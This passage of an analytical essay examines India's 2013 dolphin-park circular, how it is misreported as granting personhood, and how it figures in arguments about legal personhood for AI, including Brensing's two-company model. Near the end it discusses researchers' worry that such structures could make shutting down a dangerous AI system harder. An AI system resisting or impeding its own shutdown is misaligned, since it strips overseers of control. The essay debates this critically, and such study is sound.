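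Writing in Society & Space, Filippo Bertoni and Uli Beisel welcomed the ban but objected to its reasoning. They argued that the officials had extended human exceptionalism to one more group and still ranked humans above other animals. They wanted the officials to consider dolphins' relations with each other, with other species and with the waters they live in, and to ask how to protect those waters. Like Francione's source, they mistook the recital for official recognition of personhood, but their objection does not depend on that mistake.

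This criticism is partly unfair. The officials did describe what confinement does to cetaceans, although they cited no studies, and a circular about dolphin parks was an unlikely place to protect rivers. The Helsinki declaration also shows that people who believe in cetacean personhood can care about habitat. White shared some of the critics' concern and warned researchers against judging cetaceans only by human criteria. Still, the recital does nothing to help Gangetic dolphins, whose problem is habitat loss rather than captivity.

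The best defence of the ministry is that a claim about the cleverest animals may be a first step, because people who accept one kind of non-human person may find it harder to dismiss the next candidate. White expected the change to reach "very likely, many other nonhumans", and Giménez-Candela hoped for better animal laws "from dolphins onward". That is a prediction, and people could just as easily accept dolphins as persons and stop there. India offers little support for it so far, since the circular seems to have played no part in later court rulings on animals.

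The ministry also called cetaceans "sensitive". If it meant that they can suffer, it already had the premise Francione wanted. But the officials based personhood on "unusually high intelligence" alone and addressed suffering in the next recital.

### From personhood to a ban on shows

*Odontocetes (‘Toothed Whales’)* applies three theories of personhood and finds that toothed whales, which include dolphins, are at least borderline persons, though it adds that sentience is enough to justify greater legal protection. If dolphins are persons, or close to it, we can fairly safely infer that they have some moral rights, since part of what people usually mean by calling a being a person is that others must respect its claims.

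It is harder to say which rights dolphins should have, and the ministry did not try. In Scientific American's *Nonhuman Personhood Rights (and Wrongs)*, White proposes a limited set. Dolphins would not vote or sit on juries, but governments would have to protect them from slaughter and abuse.

The last step, that dolphin shows are wrong, follows if those rights include liberty. But a right to liberty would also rule out keeping dolphins for research, as Herman did for decades, and the ministry objected only to keeping them for entertainment. That limit makes more sense if the shows are wrong because they cause distress for a trivial purpose, which is the argument from harm.

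If someone built a sea pen in which dolphins lived as long as wild ones and showed no distress, the argument from harm would no longer support a ban. The ministry would then need to rely on either personhood or Francione's broader rule against using sentient animals. It did not need to in 2013, because the argument from harm applied to the plans it faced.

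## How the circular is used in arguments about AI personhood

Indian officials reported in the circular that scientists had suggested seeing dolphins as persons. Later writers have mostly presented this as a government decision. Annie Bauer, a student editor, wrote in The Gazelle's *Is An Animal A Person?* (2016) that India had "passed legislation" defining dolphins as nonhuman persons with rights, but Parliament had passed no such law. The law student Sanket Khandelwal wrote in *Environmental Personhood*, an April 2020 commentary in JURIST, that the ministry had "declared" cetaceans to be non-human persons.

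Khandelwal probably worked from press coverage rather than the circular. According to Khandelwal's commentary, the government stated that research had shown cetaceans to be highly intelligent and sensitive, which is almost the same wording Coelho used in 2013. In the circular, the ministry cited scientists only for the idea of personhood.

The ban rests on zoo law. Harsh Vardhan Bhati, who teaches law in India, and the law student Kavia Ahuja wrote instead that the ministry "recognized" dolphins as non-human persons and that this recognition "led to" the ban. Their post for constitutional lawyers, *Bridging Science, Ethics, and Law*, appeared on the IACL-AIDC Blog in February 2024.

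These mistakes make it look as if India has already granted dolphins rights because they are intelligent. Someone who believes this may think that showing an AI system is intelligent is enough to justify giving it rights.

The Indian case came up again in 2024, when Indigenous leaders from New Zealand, Tonga, Tahiti and the Cook Islands signed a declaration that cetaceans are legal persons. The Indian news site ThePrint reported the signing in *Pacific islands leaders grant whales & dolphins 'personhood' status*, adding in the headline that India "did it over a decade ago". But India's officials listed no rights, while the Pacific leaders listed several, including freedom, life, movement and a healthy environment. They gave the animals' importance to ecosystems as a reason, as well as their intelligence. ThePrint calls the declaration a treaty, but the signatories would probably need national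 parliaments to make those rights enforceable.

The same article describes capturing river dolphins in India as illegal and as "violating their personhood rights". The hunting ban had made capture illegal before any official used the word "person".

### Who cites it in writing about AI

Few writers on AI seem to cite the circular. The one clear example is *Who Deserves Rights First*, a blog essay by leeander, who calls it a "beach read". The author recalls headlines from 2013 that India had recognised dolphins as "non-human persons" and that Google had unveiled a lab-grown hamburger costing $330,000. They seemed to show that people were starting to give animals legal rights and to stop eating them. The author then turns to science fiction, including dolphins that pilot spacecraft, and never says whether a dolphin or a robot should get rights first.

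The post has English and Italian versions, and only the Italian one comes close to arguing from the dolphin case to AI. In it, leeander writes that non-human personhood is a status that isn't tied to a biological body and can apply to anything that expresses feelings, pain, love or justice. That test is too weak, since a chatbot can produce a sentence about pain without feeling any. It also differs from the ministry's test, which was intelligence.

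Academic writers, including those in India, mostly use examples other than the circular. *What Does It Take to Be a Human Being* (Pandey, 2020) considers whether AI systems could be citizens and cites the Supreme Court's 2014 ruling on bulls. *Humanist Dimensions of Machines* (Chaturvedi and Arya, 2023) mentions RAGHAV, an AI program that the Indian Copyright Office listed as co-author of an artwork in 2020. *The Extension of Legal Personhood in Artificial Intelligence* (Lau, 2019) argues from human rights and human dignity. None of the three mentions the dolphin ban. *Rights for Robots* (Gellers, 2021) has chapters on animal rights and the rights of nature, but its index has no entry for dolphins or cetaceans.

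The omission is most surprising in the work of Karsten Brensing, a German dolphin scientist. FIAPO cited a 2005 statement by him in its dossier against dolphinariums. In *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, Brensing (2026) argues for giving AI systems a limited form of legal personhood. He offers as precedents a river in Colombia, a river in New Zealand and an orangutan in Argentina, but does not mention the Indian circular.

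Legal scholars may ignore the circular because they look for statutes and judgments, and it is neither. They also have a more direct example of a government gesture towards machines, Saudi Arabia's 2017 announcement that it had made Sophia, a talking humanoid robot, a citizen. All of these academic authors except Brensing discuss it, as does the law professor Simon Chesterman, whose *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) calls such gestures publicity stunts. Saudi Arabia announced a status for the robot that did little to limit what its makers could do with it. India did almost the reverse when it restrained the dolphin trade without giving dolphins any status.

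### The Ganga and Yamuna ruling

These scholars are more likely to choose a river as their Indian example of a non-human person. In 2017 the Uttarakhand High Court declared the Ganges and the Yamuna to be legal persons, with the rights, duties and liabilities of a living person. According to ThePrint, the court cited New Zealand's decision a week earlier to make the Whanganui River a legal person. It appointed three officials as custodians and told them to set up a board to protect the rivers from pollution. In a second case, the court extended the same status to glaciers, lakes, forests and the air.

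Both Gellers and Chesterman cite the Ganges. In one way it is a better example than the dolphins, because judges expressly conferred a status and named people to act for the rivers. But the status did not last long. JURIST reports that the Supreme Court provisionally stayed both rulings, suspending them while it considered the challenge, while ThePrint says that the court overturned the first ruling a few months later. JURIST's account is more likely, but either way the Ganges is weak evidence that Indian law treats rivers as persons.

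According to ThePrint, the Supreme Court made its decision because, if a river has liabilities as well as rights, it is unclear who should pay when it floods a village. An AI system that was a legal person would raise the same difficulty. Chesterman gives the example of a self-driving car that is its own legal person. Its manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to claim damages from the car, which owns nothing.

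### How far the comparison with dolphins holds

The circular cannot be a binding precedent for AI because it is not a court decision. A judge hearing a claim on behalf of an AI system would have no ruling from it to follow or distinguish.

The circular has more value as a persuasive example, because it shows that a government can use the language of personhood to justify restraining people without creating a right or appointing a guardian. For example, a city that licenses amusement arcades might refuse to approve a game in which customers torment a lifelike robot, and its officials might note in their reasons that some philosophers think such robots could be persons. Their power to refuse would still come from licensing law, and the robot would gain no rights. Chesterman thinks laws against the wanton destruction of social robots might protect human sensibilities more than the robots' welfare.

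Pandey argues against rights for AI and proposes instead that people owe duties to AI systems in proportion to the systems' usefulness. Under this proposal, India could write those duties into the Directive Principles of State Policy, a set of constitutional goals that courts cannot enforce. As with the dolphins, this would restrain people without giving AI systems enforceable rights. But Pandey bases the duties on usefulness to people, whereas India's ministry objected to a way of using dolphins.

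One of the example's two weaknesses is that the ban stopped only a handful of parks, none of which had opened. A government that restricted AI products already in wide use would meet far more resistance.

Another difference between dolphins and AI systems is that people know what it means to leave a dolphin alone, because it can live in the sea without them. An AI system runs only on computers that people supply and maintain. If a company stops using a system, it is hard to say whether the company has released the system or ended it. The closest counterpart to refusing to allow a dolphinarium may be refusing to build certain systems. Chesterman discusses laws that would make it a crime to create self-aware machines, and doubts that legislators could define what they were banning.

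The ministry's moral argument, that dolphins should have rights because they are highly intelligent, is the easiest part of the circular to apply to AI, which is a reason to be wary of it. Language models write essays and computer programs, which is far beyond anything Herman's dolphins did with language. If high intelligence were enough to make something a person, some AI systems would already have at least as good a claim to personhood as dolphins.

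Anyone who rejects that conclusion needs to say what dolphins have that AI systems may lack. The most plausible answer is sentience. As Brensing explains, people infer that others are conscious from similar behaviour, similar anatomy and a shared evolutionary history. All three support the view that a dolphin in distress feels something. AI systems share only the behaviour, which is poor evidence because developers train language models on human writing that includes many descriptions of pain. Chesterman recalls Eliza, a 1960s program that rephrased what its users typed. Users often believed it understood them, even after someone had explained how it worked.

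Weak evidence of sentience does not prove that AI systems lack it. Chesterman writes that machines "do not suffer; they simulate response", but also concedes that people do not yet understand consciousness even in themselves. That concession makes the first claim harder to support. Chaturvedi and Arya appeal to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent formal system able to express basic arithmetic contains statements it can neither prove nor disprove. They take this to mean that a machine's reasoning will always have gaps or contradictions, so a machine can only mimic a human mind. But a limit on what a system can prove is not evidence about whether it can feel, and human reasoning has gaps and contradictions too.

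White's fuller definition of a person would be harder for an AI system to meet than the ministry's. Its first criterion is being alive, which today's AI systems are not. Another is having sensations, and nobody knows whether they do. White's case for dolphins therefore does not apply to AI, however intelligent the systems become.

The ministry also argued that captivity harms dolphins, an argument with no clear equivalent for AI. Scientists can study this harm by comparing captive dolphins with wild ones, but there are no wild AI systems, and it is unclear which conditions would count as captivity for them. A developer might find that a model produces more distressed-sounding text in some tasks than in others, but would still not know whether it suffered.

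One response is to take precautions before anyone knows whether AI systems can feel. Brensing compares two possible mistakes, drawing on the philosopher Jeff Sebo's work on how to treat beings that might be sentient. Giving moral weight to a system that feels nothing wastes money and complicates the law, while treating a feeling system as an object may cause severe suffering that people cannot undo. The second mistake looks worse, so some precaution seems reasonable.

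This argument is better than the ministry's because it does not require anyone to show that an AI system is a person. But it gives stronger support to precautions that are easy to adopt and reverse than to legal personhood. Brensing accepts that personhood creates contracts and property claims that are hard to undo. A legislature could reduce the risk of cruelty without creating such contracts and claims, as India did for dolphins.

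### Personhood without a claim about minds

Chesterman distinguishes inherent reasons for making something a legal person, which are based on its moral worth, from instrumental reasons, which are based on the convenience of treating it as a person. The dolphin recital gives an inherent reason. Companies are legal persons for instrumental reasons, and Brensing uses them as the model for AI.

In a grant application on the funding site Manifund, Brensing reports having spent ten years as scientific director of the German office of Whale and Dolphin Conservation. In 2012 Brensing founded a group that campaigns for the law to recognise cognitively advanced animals as persons. In the application, Brensing compares the question of how to treat autonomous AI systems with that of how to treat cetaceans. But the AI proposal does not claim that the systems are conscious, which is a notable change of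 approach for someone from the dolphin rights movement.

It tries to solve a problem of responsibility instead. An AI system may act in a way that its developer did not program, its owner did not order and its user did not expect. If the action harms someone, the victim may struggle to show who is liable. The proposed solution uses two companies:

- A holding company, which a human controls, owns and directs the second company. It can veto decisions and shut the operation down.
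- An operating company signs contracts, owns assets and sells services. An AI system runs its daily business, within purposes that its founding documents set out.

The operating company would publish quarterly reports and have an annual audit. If it broke the law or had a serious security breach, the holding company would suspend the AI system's authority and take over. Brensing suggests setting up the companies in Cyprus or Malta, where existing law allows one company to be the director of another.

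Under this plan, the operating company is the legal person, and the AI system manages the company without becoming a person itself. The word "personhood" in the paper's title therefore overstates the AI system's legal status, much as it overstated the status of dolphins in headlines.

Suppose the operating company sells translations, and an error in a contract costs a client €2 million. The client benefits from knowing whom to sue, but if the company has only €50,000, the client must seek the rest from the holding company. Brensing describes the holding company as bearing "ultimate legal liability", yet elsewhere relies on courts to pierce the corporate veil, which means making owners pay a company's debts. Brensing acknowledges that courts do this when someone has used the company to evade legal obligations, so an honest mistake by an underfunded company might not qualify. The holding company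 could guarantee the debts, or the law could require insurance, but either remedy would work without calling the AI system a person.

The plan is also not entirely neutral about the status of AI. The AI-run operating company would give half of its net profits to research, legal work and political advocacy, including advocacy for the possible legal recognition of artificial entities.

The project is at an early stage. Brensing says a pilot company in Cyprus is under development. The Manifund application is for $10,000 to cover legal advice, travel and a website. The plan excludes registering a company during the six-month grant.

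### Opposition to AI personhood

The main objection to the company model is that it would help people escape blame. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they cause. Joanna Bryson and two co-authors argued that this status could shield the people behind a machine from liability, and the idea went no further. Lynn LoPucki, a law professor, warned that year that companies run by algorithms could evade responsibility and assist crime. Brensing replies that a human-controlled holding company would keep people accountable, but that depends on the holding company's duty to pay for damage.

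Chesterman thinks that most states could make AI systems legal persons, but that no state has to and none should for now. Businesses already use software to make binding contracts, and the law treats the software as acting for its user. The chapter recommends making code traceable, imposing strict duties of oversight and requiring money to be available for victims. It also allows for corporate structures for AI systems, provided any limit on liability is transparent and follows ordinary company law. Chesterman's position is therefore closer to Brensing's than the titles of their works suggest.

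Other critics are concerned about human rights. Lau argues that the kind of legal personhood that protects human dignity depends on consciousness or intentionality, which AI systems lack. Chaturvedi and Arya worry that rights for machines could push aside the claims of vulnerable people. These objections apply more strongly to an argument like the ministry's, which treats personhood as a mark of moral worth, than to the case of a company with an AI manager, and Lau explicitly treats companies as a separate case.

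In the Manifund application, Brensing reports that senior researchers worry legal personhood would make it harder to shut down a dangerous system, and answers that the two-company structure would make a shutdown "legally cleaner, not harder". The paper gives the researchers' worry some support, since it lists as a benefit of the structure that an arbitrary or secretive shutdown would bring legal exposure and damage to reputation. These consequences are meant to protect the AI system from abuse, but they could also make a cautious owner hesitate in an emergency.

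Legislators could settle the matter by reserving legal personhood for human beings and their institutions, an option Chesterman lists. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from legal personhood. A bar on AI personhood alone might not stop Brensing's plan, because the legal person in it is an ordinary company. Limiting personhood to humans and their institutions would also exclude dolphins and rivers, though a government could still ban dolphin shows.
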